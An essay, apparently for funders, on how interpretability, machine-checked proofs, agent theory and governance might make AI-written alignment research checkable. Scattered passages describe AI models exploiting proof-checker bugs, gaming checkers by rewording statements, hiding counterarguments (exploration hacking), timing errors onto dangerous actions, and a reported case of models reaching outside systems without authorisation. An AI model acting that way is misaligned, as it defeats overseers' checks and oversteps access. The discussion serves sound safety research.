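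The two companies now use interpretability in fairly similar ways. Anthropic reads its descriptions for general themes and tries to confirm findings by other methods before fully trusting them. Nanda recommends interpretability as one imperfect safeguard among several, partly because its mistakes may differ from those of other methods. Robert Wiblin said in his interview series that Nanda considers the most ambitious version of the field "probably dead".

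### Where grants can add something

If checking is easy, interpretability is one check among several and may not be the cheapest. Karvonen and colleagues' method mostly involves editing prompts and rerunning the model, and a complete investigation costs about $1 to $2.

Interpretability could be worth more if checking is hard, because it might catch problems that every reviewer of the output misses. In the earlier example of ten safety papers that share one theory, a check of the model's internals that did not depend on that theory would lower the remaining risk from 2.5% to 2.1% if it caught 15% of schemers, and to 1.2% if it caught half. But an interpretation of the internals can also rest on a mistaken theory, and people would have to be able to recognize when it does.

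The safest interpretability research to fund produces findings that people can confirm by other means. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered some English questions in Russian, descriptions of its activations suggested that it was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. They could confirm the problem from the data without relying on the descriptions. Such leads are useful whether or not checking AI work is easier than doing it.

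Models with planted behaviours also keep much of their value in both cases, because their makers know what was planted. However, planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that develop naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on models trained in many different ways, since tools that helped with their easier models often failed on the harder ones. A funder could pay for models that are harder to audit, models with nothing hidden in them, and auditors who did not help build the tools.

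Treating a lack of suspicious readings as proof of safety depends much more on the premise that checking is easier than doing. People would need to know that the tool would have revealed a problem, and that is hardest to establish for the advanced models that matter most. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who has read about tools that reveal an AI's "true thoughts" will treat a clean reading as exoneration. Funding research that produces more convincing descriptions of a model's internals without testing them could make this worse.

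AI companies already pay for much of the interpretability research. Arb Research lists interpretability teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Amodei says Anthropic also invests in interpretability start-ups and hopes to gain a commercial advantage in industries that need explanations for decisions. A donor who funds another general-purpose interpretability tool may therefore duplicate what companies would do anyway.

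Some philanthropic money has gone towards testing whether interpretability tools are useful. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered about $40 million across 21 research areas, seven of them on making models more transparent. It noted that interpretability had rarely outperformed methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs. It gave priority to practical applications and asked for standard benchmarks to compare the tools. Much of this work suits universities and independent groups, since Sheshadri and colleagues have released their 56 models and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released natural language autoencoders for several open models.

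## Formal guarantees and machine-checked proofs

Interpretability researchers can find signs of deception but struggle to show that there is none. A mathematical proof can rule something out in every case, including those nobody has tested, and a computer can check the proof however long it is. Proofs are therefore the clearest example of work that is easier to check than to produce.

### How a proof checker works

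Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics. To prove that the square of an even number is even, someone might write the number as 2k, square it to get 4k², and rewrite that as 2 × 2k², which is even. A Lean proof has to justify every step with a definition, a rule of logic or an earlier theorem, including steps that a textbook would skip. A small program called the kernel checks the proof and rejects it if any step doesn't follow. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or why, so people can accept a proof from an AI they don't trust.

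They do have to trust the kernel, and in 2026 AI models found bugs in Lean's. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recalls a worry that AI agents might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner has not seen one try unless asked to. The usual protection is to run several checkers written by different programmers, which are unlikely to share a bug. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes four extra kernels that now come with Lean. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under heavy human supervision. It also wrote a proof that con-leche's checking method never accepts a false statement, provided ordinary set theory is consistent. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still introduce errors, so Lean also includes a translation of con-leche into a second programming language.

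On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read, but Lean's users certified it as correct the next day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes the checks. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two separate tools confirmed that it proves exactly the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Several checkers then went through an exported copy of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

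The checking was quick. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the checker con-leche took 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and another checker took about 28 minutes on 80. Five days after the release, a group at Anthropic used Claude to produce a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that six kernels accepted this version the next day. Understanding the proof takes much longer. Rubinstein's guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by November 22 and still relied on thirteen hypotheses it did not prove. So people can already rely on a result they could not have produced and have not yet fully explained. If the verification premise holds, the same will be possible in alignment research.

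A proof checker also stays reliable when an AI makes a huge number of attempts. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, tested this on small program-writing tasks by comparing two ways of picking the best of many candidate programs: running each one to see whether it worked, and scoring each one with a simple statistical model based on surface features. With one candidate, the average true score was 0.08 out of 1. With 2,048 candidates, running the programs raised it to 0.83, while the statistical model reached only 0.10, less than it had achieved with fewer candidates. In a larger set of tasks the statistical model's results levelled off instead of getting worse, and human reviewers are far better judges than this model. Still, Leike's hope of using the best of a million ideas needs a checker more like running the programs than like the statistical model.

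### Getting the statement right

The Riemann hypothesis was unusually convenient because mathematicians had already stated it precisely. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) published a formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* 16 months before the proof. The statement fits on one line once the library has defined the zeta function, and experts had vetted it carefully.

Short statements can still be wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a plausible but faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so setting all three to 0 gives a counterexample. This mistake would be noticed because nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous,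 since it can have a valid proof.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but someone who knew only that the code had passed the checker could easily have assumed so. Other statements are too long to inspect at a glance. A recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. One commentator had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions.

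Before proving anything about an AI system, people have to decide what statement to prove. Wentworth gives an extreme example of this difficulty in the discussion under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. He argues that he could not write a formal test for which refrigerator is best for him, even if the test could include a perfect simulation of him, because neither what he says he wants nor what he chooses quite matches his long-term values. He also imagines paying a contractor to write part of an app in C. Formal tools could in principle confirm that the code does what he wants and has no security holes. But he thinks that expressing what he wants formally would take at least as much work as writing the code, and that a security expert would distrust the tools' assumptions anyway.

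Some software is easier to specify than safe AI behavior. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes an AI that converted the compression library zlib from C to Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, for every compression level and every file under about a gigabyte. The theorem is only a few lines long. However, a program that left files unchanged would also satisfy it. People can spot that gap because they know what compression is for, but they have a much vaguer idea of everything a powerful AI system must not do.

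### Can AI write the criteria?

A developer could ask an AI to write the specification and then have people check it. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that judge answers well are also good at writing the criteria. In the simplest experiment, a model received 15 words and a rule, such as containing a double letter. It either judged each word separately or listed all the words that fitted. The score ran from 0 to 1 and fell when the model accepted wrong words or missed right ones. The smallest model in the Qwen2.5 family scored 0.60 for judging and 0.26 for listing. The largest, 24 times the size, scored 0.77 and 0.48.

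Another experiment gave models a task closer to writing a specification. The models wrote automatic tests for programming problems, and the researchers ran these tests on programs they had already sorted into right and wrong. The same models also judged the programs directly. The table uses the same 0-to-1 score for both. The GPT-5.1 and Claude results come from 80 problems and the Qwen results from 164.

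| Model | Judging programs directly | Writing tests for them |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, smallest | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5, largest | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.1 with reasoning | 0.92 | 0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with reasoning | 0.96 | 0.86 |

Most of the tests were too strict. They included made-up requirements or expected the wrong output, so they rejected many correct programs. Letting the model reason before answering helped Claude a lot but did not help GPT-5.1, whose lower score could be due to chance. With the word lists, reasoning removed nearly all of the gap. Even small models did almost perfectly when they could turn the given rule into a short program instead of listing the words. The models therefore had most trouble when they had to work out the criteria from a loose description, which is all anyone has for safe behaviour.

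Tests that are too strict waste good work, but a safety specification can be too lax, which is worse. If it lists harms to avoid, every harm its author forgets makes it too lax, and such omissions are hard to notice. When researchers planted errors in answer keys, models detected wrong entries six to seven times as often as missing ones.

One remedy was to discard any set of tests that rejected a program known to be correct. Only 5% to 39% of the sets remained, but they usually rejected 5% or less of the correct programs, compared with 58% to 92% before the filtering. Safety specifications for advanced AI can't be filtered in the same way, because nobody has an advanced AI system known to be safe. People writing a specification can still test it on individual actions that everybody agrees are safe or unsafe.

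### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) sets out a plan for using proofs on AI systems. The plan needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier then provides a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in the world the model describes. Such a proof covers one particular system, unlike asymptotic guarantees for training protocols, which concern what a training method would produce in the limit.

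The proof can cover systems that involve chance. One method is to find a function that gives every state of the system a score of zero or more. The score must be at least 1 in every unsafe state, and its expected value must never rise from one step to the next. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then no higher than the starting score. If the world model is right and an AI controlling a power grid starts with a score of 0.001, the chance that it ever causes a blackout is at most one in a thousand. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, notes that checking certificates of this general kind takes far less work than finding them, so AI can do the finding.

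A proof like this is only as good as the world model and the specification. In the worst case, every serious error in either of them leads to harm, and the chance of harm is

(1 − m) × b + m

where b is the proved limit and m is the probability of a serious error. With b at 0.1% and m at 5%, the result is 5.1%. A better proof that lowers b to one in a million only brings it down to 5.0%, while halving m brings it down to 2.6%.

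ARIA, a British government research agency, has backed the idea with £59 million through its Safeguarded AI programme. Dalrymple, who then led the programme, compared its goal to the safety assurances people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation (ARIA, 2024). ARIA planned to develop a "gatekeeper" AI that would check other AI agents' actions in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. It hoped that success would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind such gatekeepers.

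The programme has since changed direction twice. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that it had cancelled an £18 million strand of machine-learning research because AI had progressed faster than he expected. He now thought that ordinary commercial models would soon have many of the abilities the research was meant to develop. ARIA moved the £18 million to open-source tools for writing models and specifications and checking proofs. By May 2026, Nora Ammann had taken over as director, and the programme had also given up on timely international agreement about gatekeepers. It now aims to make society more resilient to AI, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page invites teams to build secure software with machine-checked proofs, in eight-week cycles, while a separate team tries to break it.

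### How far proofs can reach

Sceptics doubt that anyone can write adequate models of physical and social systems. One commenter on Wentworth's post argued that physical objects such as air conditioners are probably much harder to check than proofs, and suggested asking the AI for a proof along with its work. But the proof would describe a mathematical model of the air conditioner, and somebody would still have to check that model against the real air conditioner. Reddy M and Karmakar consider it an unsolved problem to turn empirical claims, such as that a drug target is promising, into formal statements.

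Large projects make the comparison harder still. Wentworth imagines a hundred workers who build an expensive product that can be launched only once, and that fails if any one of them makes a mistake. If it fails, a worker who made one small connector can't tell whether that connector caused the failure. A world model with a hundred necessary parts would have the same problem. People could test the parts separately, but if the model turned out to be wrong after the AI was released, they might have no chance to repair it.

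Formal guarantees are probably harder to get for social systems. Engineers have good equations for how electricity flows through a grid, but nobody has equations as good for how voters or officials would respond to advice from an AI. People also disagree about which responses would count as harm. Ammann accepts part of this objection. For fields with uncertain causes, such as epidemiology and macroeconomics, her plan allows for proving that a model is consistent instead of correct, though a consistent model can still give bad predictions.

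The best reply is that narrow guarantees are worth having even if broad ones are out of reach. Software suits proofs because the computer running it follows rules that people designed and wrote down. In HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people aboard. One of these components was the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system. Such verification did not become common in the past because the work of writing proofs grew too fast with the size of the software. As a next step, Dalrymple suggested a verified firewall to protect connections between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure.

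Secure software would help against human attackers and limit what a misaligned AI could break into, but it wouldn't reveal whether the AI was misaligned. If Wentworth is right that a single necessary property people can't check can be enough to block delegation, then proofs that software is secure wouldn't make it safe to hand alignment research over to AI, however many there were.

### Paying for specifications instead of proofs

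AI has made machine-checked proofs much easier to produce. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can formally verify their own results. The field is also attracting private money. In October 2026 the computer scientist Ilya Sergey and colleagues launched &Truth, a company that aims to specify all the world's software and prove it correct and secure.

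Some invented numbers show how this changes the value of a grant. Suppose a verified piece of software costs £100,000: £20,000 for the specification and world model, and £80,000 for the proof. If AI makes the proof 90% cheaper, the total falls to £28,000, and the specification and model make up 71% of it. A tool that cuts their cost by a quarter would have saved 5% of the old total but saves 18% of the new one. More software is also worth verifying at the lower price, so demand for specifications rises.

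Paying people to write proofs therefore brings a much lower return than it did a few years ago. The return on training AI models to write them has probably fallen too, which is why ARIA cancelled its own grant. People who can read formal statements and notice what is missing have become more valuable. A funder could pay them to write and vet definitions before anyone needs them, as Loeffler and Stoll did for the Riemann hypothesis. It could also pay for tools that show reviewers the edge cases and hidden assumptions in a specification. ARIA already funds some of this work, but its programme has little more than a year left.

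The kernel works equally well whether or not checking alignment research is easier than doing it, but the value of better specifications depends partly on the answer. If checking is easier, people with AI help could judge long specifications for complicated systems, and guarantees could gradually spread from firewalls to power grids and perhaps to AI agents. If it isn't, they would miss too many omissions for such guarantees to mean much, and the money is better spent on properties that a few experts can fully read and debate. A funder could find out how long a specification people can reliably review by planting omissions in specifications of increasing length and counting how many the reviewers catch.

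## Agent foundations and other alignment theory

Agent foundations research tries to find exact definitions of words such as "deceive", "goal" and "harm". A specification for safe AI would need these definitions, and nobody has them. The field appeals most to people who doubt that anyone will be able to check AI-written alignment research.

### Why doubters start with concepts

Wentworth sets out the argument in *Why Agent Foundations?*. Suppose people label an AI's plans as good or bad, and training makes the AI pursue whatever they label good. Things that look good usually are good in everyday life, but this becomes less reliable when something searches very hard for whatever looks best. Wentworth illustrates this problem, known as Goodhart's law, with a story about a Soviet nail factory. When planners rewarded the factory for the number of nails, it made tiny useless ones, and when they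 switched to total weight, it made heavy lumps. An AI that searches for plans people will approve could similarly exploit their mistakes.

Wentworth thinks the right concept can prevent this. His example is a secure device that leaks radio signals. It isn't enough for an engineer to ensure that the leaked signal has zero correlation with the secret signals inside. Suppose the secret is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the device leaks its square. The correlation is zero, yet anyone who picks up a leaked 0 knows the secret. The engineer should instead require zero mutual information, which measures everything one signal reveals about another. No analysis of the leak could then recover anything about the secret. The device that leaks the square fails this requirement because its mutual information is about 0.92 bits.

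Wentworth calls a mathematical formulation that survives this kind of pressure a "True Name". He wants True Names for optimisation, goals, abstraction and other parts of agency. He thinks work in mathematics and physics is easy to check because those fields already have such concepts. Alignment doesn't have them yet, so he thinks finding them comes first.

One reader objected that nobody can confirm zero mutual information from a finite number of measurements. Wentworth answered that errors do little damage if they are small everywhere. If a measure of how good a plan is never differs from the truth by more than ε, the plan with the highest score is at most 2ε worse than the best plan, because the measure can overrate the top-scoring plan by at most ε and underrate the best one by at most ε. Goodhart's law causes harm when a measure works in familiar cases and is far off in unfamiliar ones.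 This is a good answer, but it sets a high standard, because a definition of harm would have to stay close to what people mean even in situations nobody has yet seen.

People sometimes succeed without exact concepts. Markets and reputations led to good nails long before anyone had a mathematical theory of either. Wentworth accepts that alignment might also succeed by accident, but points out that people have repeatedly got markets and encryption wrong, often disastrously.

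### What success would look like

One research target is a theory of when two minds must share a concept. An AI might predict the same events as people while representing them in completely different terms. If it had no counterpart to "human" or "dead", nobody could point to those concepts inside it. *Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions under which a translation between the two minds' concepts must exist. Wentworth spent much of 2023 and 2024 on this idea.

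Suppose someone tosses a bent coin 1,000 times in the morning and 1,000 times in the afternoon. Once you know the coin's chance of landing heads (its bias), the morning's tosses don't help you predict the afternoon's. You could also estimate the bias from either session alone, usually to within about three percentage points. A hidden quantity with both of these properties is called a natural latent.

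Suppose an AI describes the coin with a different internal variable, V, that accounts for everything the two sessions have in common. If V left the bias uncertain, you could learn more about the bias from the morning's tosses, and so learn something new about the afternoon's. But V already accounts for everything the sessions share, so it must also determine the bias. The AI therefore has the concept of the coin's bias in some form. The argument is exact if each session fixes the bias completely, and approximate if each nearly does. The conditions are also necessary, in that without them nobody can be sure that every accurate model will contain their concept.

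Wentworth's *The Plan* (2023) describes how such results might help. Researchers would understand agency and abstraction well enough to interpret an AI reliably, look among its internal concepts for a good goal, and redirect its planning towards that goal. If they could show that "human" meets the conditions, they would know that an AI with a good enough model of the world contains a matching concept. They could then look for that concept, and they would have more than a handful of test results as evidence of what they had found.

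That is a long way off, because the theorem guarantees that a translation exists but somebody still has to work out which words refer to which parts of the AI's model. *Natural Latents* describes the theorem's conditions as only a first step, and nobody has shown that a concept like "harm" meets them the way the bias of a coin does. One critic thinks this research clarifies some extremely simple cases, but that concepts in general are far more varied.

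It is also hard for outsiders to tell whether the field is making progress. *Agent foundations* describes the work as not really mathematics and not really science. A scientific theory has to predict observations and a theorem has to follow from its axioms, but a definition of "goal" can lead to many valid theorems and still miss what people mean by the word. Wentworth's test is to show, by proof and by experiment, that anything meeting the definition also has the other properties people expect. According to *The Plan* (2025), he and his colleagues get feedback by applying their mathematics to ordinary physical systems. This can expose a bad definition early, though a definition that works for those systems might still fail for an AI.

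### Who would recognise a good theory?

If people can't judge alignment research, it isn't obvious how they would recognise a correct theory of agency. Leike raised this problem in the discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, where he argued that people with a good proposal would struggle to convince anyone to use it. Christiano made a similar objection to Wentworth's counting argument that far more proposals look good than are good. Christiano said the same count applies to a person trying to write something that looks like good alignment work. The result also doesn't depend on the reviewer's skill, which he found obviously wrong. He thought people would learn more by imagining they had delegated the work to sociopathic humans.

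These objections pose a dilemma for Wentworth. If people can recognise a True Name when they see one, as Christiano believes, an AI could propose thousands of candidates and people could pick out the right one. The verification premise would then hold for the part of alignment that Wentworth considers most important. If people can't, a human theorist who found a True Name couldn't be confident in it or persuade a developer to rely on it.

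Wentworth replied that human authors can observe their own reasoning and don't have to judge only the result. This distinguishes human work from AI work. As another participant put it, a human proposal may contain honest mistakes, but probably no one has selected it for looking safe while being unsafe. However, a funder is rarely the author. Wentworth thinks authors can pass on some of the benefit by making their thinking clear to readers who know what to look for.

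People also misreport how they think. In an interview recorded in June for 80,000 Hours (Reed, 2026), Irving said he often guesses an answer by instinct and produces the reasoning afterwards. An author can therefore sincerely describe a line of thought that never happened. Wentworth's reply gives a funder good reason to worry less about sabotage by human theorists, but little reason to think the theorists are right.

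Wei Dai, a programmer known for his work on cryptography, expected people to adopt bad proposals because they accept informal arguments with hidden flaws, which is the opposite of the mistake Leike described. He added that formalising the argument doesn't help much, since people still need an informal argument that the formal concept matches the idea they started with. He also asked how people who had learned to distrust their intuitions and kept searching for flaws would know when it was safe to stop and run the system.

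This counts against agent foundations at least as much as against AI-written research, because the field's main product is formal versions of informal ideas. AI could make the problem worse. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) warns that an AI rewarded only for getting a proof past a checker will keep revising the formal statement until the checker accepts it, which may produce a valid proof of something the author never claimed.

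Christiano answered that good ciphers, attacks on ciphers and arguments that a definition is inadequate are all easier to recognise than to produce. Wei Dai replied with the example of AES, a widely used cipher. He guessed that designing it took perhaps a tenth of the effort people had spent learning to recognise a good cipher, and noted that despite that effort, nobody has proved AES secure.

Both of them could be right, because people can reuse what they learn about judging. If learning to judge ciphers takes ten times as much work as designing one, checking the first cipher looks much harder than designing it. Spread over a hundred ciphers, the same learning adds only a tenth of the work of designing each one. Cryptographers today find checking fairly easy because earlier cryptographers did that work. This may be the best argument for agent foundations, since alignment researchers have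 not yet done the equivalent work and AI systems could soon produce a great many proposals for people to judge.

Giving reviewers more time may not be enough if they don't know what to look for. One participant extended the earlier example, in which 2^100 proposals are correct, by guessing that 2^200 would convince an expert given a month to study them and 2^150 would convince one given five years. A proposal picked at random from those that passed the five-year review would still have only a 2^−50 chance of being correct, or about one in a quadrillion. The numbers are invented, and real authors don't choose proposals at random.

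### Theory as a filter for AI research

Resolution does theory for a different reason, which is that theory can help people check what AI produces. Researchers from the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and from Timaeus, a group that applies the mathematics of learning to alignment, founded Resolution in 2026. They wrote in their launch announcement that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", but they don't plan to finish the theory before handing work to AI.

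As Irving explained in the interview, part of the reasoning is that AI may speed up theory more than experiments, because models are better at tasks with a clear test of success and a proof is either valid or not. Theory also gives people another way to reject bad ideas. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* contrasts this with experimental work that only tries to raise a score.

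Suppose an AI produces 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are sound. If an experiment passes every sound idea and 20% of the rest, 280 survive and 36% of them are sound. If a theoretical test has the same error rates, and its errors are independent of the experiment's, 136 ideas pass both and 74% of those are sound. The gain is smaller when both tests rest on the same false assumption.

The slogan about a thousand experiments is too strong as a general rule. Resolution expects its proofs to be about simplified models, and says experiments can always add confidence, even after a formal proof. If the simplified model leaves out whatever makes a real system dangerous, a proof about it may be worth less than one good experiment.

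Resolution is pursuing several kinds of theory because it doesn't know which will work. Learning theory studies how training shapes what a model does in new situations. Irving described a DeepMind project, Sparrow, whose model had learned to avoid racist statements when answering factual questions. Once the team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. A good theory would have let the team predict that the model's training on factual questions would not carry over to poetry. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* describes the goal as finding what drives the learning process and turning it into "levers of control".

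Research on heuristic arguments follows ARC's approach of estimating how often a model would misbehave. Game theory can show which strategies AIs might settle into when they train against each other. A safe strategy doesn't help if practical training never reaches it, so game theorists need help from learning theorists.

Irving would also like a simple mathematical model of the cycle in which an AI generates data and then trains on it. The model should reproduce known effects such as subliminal learning. In one example, a model that preferred owls generated lists of numbers, and another model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. A mathematical model like this would be easier to judge than a definition of agency, because it either reproduces the effect or doesn't.

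### What an asymptotic guarantee covers

An asymptotic guarantee applies to a training method, whereas the formal guarantees in the previous section apply to one finished system. It is a proof that, after enough training, the system misbehaves in at most a tolerable fraction ε of cases. UK AISI's alignment team chose this approach in 2025 as a middle course between experiments on current models, which might give too little assurance about later ones, and a full proof about a real AI, which might be too hard to achieve.

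Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, show how such a guarantee could support an argument that a system is safe. They imagine an AI company that uses debate to train a research agent to be honest. The company would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the agent close to the best strategies for the debate game.
2. An agent using those strategies makes mistakes in only a small fraction of cases.
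3. Continued training keeps the error rate low while the agent is in use.
4. The agent can't cause unacceptable harm at that error rate.

Mathematicians can hope to prove the second claim because it concerns the rules of the game. The first concerns a real neural network. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers in many small steps, and nobody has proved that this finds the best strategy, or even one close to it. According to Resolution, some reinforcement learning algorithms have asymptotic guarantees but neural networks do not, and it does not aim to prove any for them. Its theorems will assume that training goes well in certain ways, and it will use experiments to try to bring real training closer to those assumptions.

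The assumptions could fail because of the model itself. A debater might deliberately never try a good counterargument, to keep it hidden from people, so training would never reward it. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to rule out this behavior, which researchers call exploration hacking, but they would rather tackle it than look for scheming because it is easier to define. A developer would only have to show that the model isn't passing up large rewards. Even then, the guarantee might require an impractical amount of training.

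The harm from the remaining errors depends on which actions they affect. Suppose an agent takes a million actions with an error rate of 0.1%, and only 100 of those actions could do serious harm. If its 1,000 errors fall at random, the expected number of harmful ones is 0.1. If the agent can choose when to err, it can get all 100 dangerous actions wrong and still stay within the guaranteed 0.1% error rate. Standard learning theory assumes that errors are random, while UK AISI's team regards errors under the model's control as the worst case.

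Buhl and colleagues therefore limit their argument to settings where a few bad decisions do little damage. Their agent works in a data centre with no outside connection for perhaps 12 hours at a time before the company resets the data centre. In such a setting, with a perfect training objective, the total loss compared with an aligned system grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of decisions, so four times as many decisions would only double the bound. This bound is of little use where one decision could be catastrophic, and Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument from their sketch.

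### How long theory might take

Irving thinks the time needed depends on how deep the mathematics is. If alignment needs an elaborate theory, it could take decades, but in June he thought superintelligence would most likely arrive within two to three years. Few people have tried to model AIs that combine limited reasoning time with learned shortcuts, though, and he thinks researchers could make progress on that in six months to a year. He cautioned that being hopeful does not mean he thinks success is highly likely.

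AI already helps with proofs. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes a system that completed machine-checked proofs for several research-level problems in theoretical computer science. Finding new concepts is harder. In the experiments on the theory of algorithms reported in *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (2026), AI agents were good at combining known ideas but rarely had fundamentally new ones. When reviewers exposed a flaw, the agents often patched it instead of trying a more original approach. Models have improved a great deal since that paper appeared in March, as November's machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows. But mathematicians had already stated the hypothesis precisely, so the proof is little evidence of whether AI can choose the right definitions for alignment. Resolution thinks choosing definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics.

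Suppose a research programme would take 20 years without AI: 5 to find definitions and 15 to prove and test their consequences. If AI makes the proving and testing 20 times faster, the total falls to 5 years and 9 months, and speeding up that part further can't reduce it below 5 years. A one-year programme with the same proportions would take about three and a half months. AI might save more time than this if quicker failures also help theorists discard bad definitions sooner. Wentworth expects human understanding to remain the main limit, since people need it to distinguish real progress from "slop". He plans to keep working on foundations until very late.

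### Two reasons to pay for theory

If a funder supports theory as a hedge in case AI work proves hard to check, it should pay people to build their own understanding without relying on AI results they can't judge. It should give grants lasting several years to individuals or small groups, including some who disagree about which concepts matter. Christiano gave two reasons why such work could be useful even if AI later does most alignment research. People who have done a lot of it are more likely to know what to look for, and some steps have to follow others, so extra money at the last minute can't replace an early start. The hedge is weak if nobody can recognise a good theory, so a funder should favour concepts that outsiders can test on ordinary systems.

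Theory that makes AI research easier to check calls for different spending, on computing power, engineers, and experiments that test whether a theorem's assumptions hold for real models. The money could also bring in mathematicians and computer scientists who have never worked on alignment. UK AISI's team estimated in 2025 that existing problems alone, most of which people can work on separately, could occupy ten times as many alignment theorists.

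This second kind of theory still relies to some extent on the verification premise. Bowkis and colleagues argue that human approval doesn't show that work on hard-to-supervise tasks is correct, and judging whether a theorem has important implications for a real AI is probably such a task. If people can't make that judgement, AI could give them thousands of valid proofs about the wrong models. A funder who spends 30% of its budget on theory, two-thirds of it on AI-assisted projects, has only about 10% of its budget in work that doesn't depend on checking AI output.

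Proofs that an alignment method can't work are useful. Three of the best-known results in complexity theory show that whole families of methods can't settle P versus NP, the field's most famous open problem. Irving wants alignment researchers to value such obstacles as highly as successes. A proof that one kind of oversight fails for AI more capable than humans would save developers from relying on it, and would strengthen the case for slowing AI development if they had no better method.

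## Governance and slowing development

Even if nobody can tell a sound solution to alignment from a persuasive but flawed one, developers can avoid disaster by not building the dangerous system until somebody can. This is the main argument for moving money from alignment research to governance when checking is hard.

Suppose one in ten proposed solutions is sound, and reviewers approve all the sound ones. If they also approve 90% of the unsound ones, an approved proposal has an 11% chance of being sound, barely more than the 10% chance it had before review. To raise that chance to 90%, reviewers would have to reject about 99% of the unsound proposals. A developer whose reviewers fall far short of that learns little from their approval, however many proposals an AI produces.

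Waiting helps only if something improves in the meantime. People might learn to judge solutions better, as cryptographers did with ciphers. If even AIs as good as the best human researchers can't solve the problem, Carlsmith sees two options, which are never to build superintelligence or to enhance human researchers, for example through whole brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a person's brain on a computer). These researchers might have human values from the start, so people would have more reason to trust their work. Carlsmith worries that enhancing researchers would mean holding AI back for too long, especially if AI is advancing quickly.

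### MIRI's move from research to policy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, has moved from mainly technical research to mainly policy work. By MIRI's own account, it spent roughly 2006 to 2012 building communities concerned with existential risk and better reasoning. In 2013 it turned to agent foundations, and from 2017 to 2020 it focused on new research directions involving much more engineering. Longterm Wiki reports that MIRI later acknowledged its main research effort had "largely failed". In 2024 MIRI made policy and communications its top focus. It kept a little alignment research and set up a team for technical questions in governance.

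Harlan (2024) explains in *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter* that MIRI had become more pessimistic about humanity solving alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to stop development. As of May 2026, Longterm Wiki described MIRI as advocating a halt to the development of increasingly general AI models.

MIRI's stated reason for favoring a slowdown is lack of time, but Yudkowsky's view of checking helps explain why it doesn't expect AI to make up for the shortage. In *AGI Ruin*, an essay that MIRI's strategy update (2024) recommends to newcomers, he argues that no AI output is both simple enough for people to check and powerful enough to save the world. If he is right, people can't safely hand alignment research to AI, and delay is the main hope left.

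MIRI's change of strategy is only weak evidence that checking is hard. It shows that an organisation with years of experience in agent foundations stopped expecting the field to succeed in time. Wentworth shares many of the doubts about checking but still works on theory. His work also needs time, so a funder who backs it has a reason to back a slowdown too.

### Why easy checking isn't enough

Even if checking is easy, it protects people only if developers do it, allow enough time for it and act on what they find.

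In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some transcripts, which staff discovered in August while preparing material for METR and which revealed a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

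A model's break-in to a real system isn't especially hard to recognize once someone reads the right transcript. In this case, nobody looked at the transcript for seven months, and Anthropic found the gap while preparing to share records with outsiders. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is blog, 2026) describes another lapse, in which the company failed to notice an eleven-month gap in one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse.

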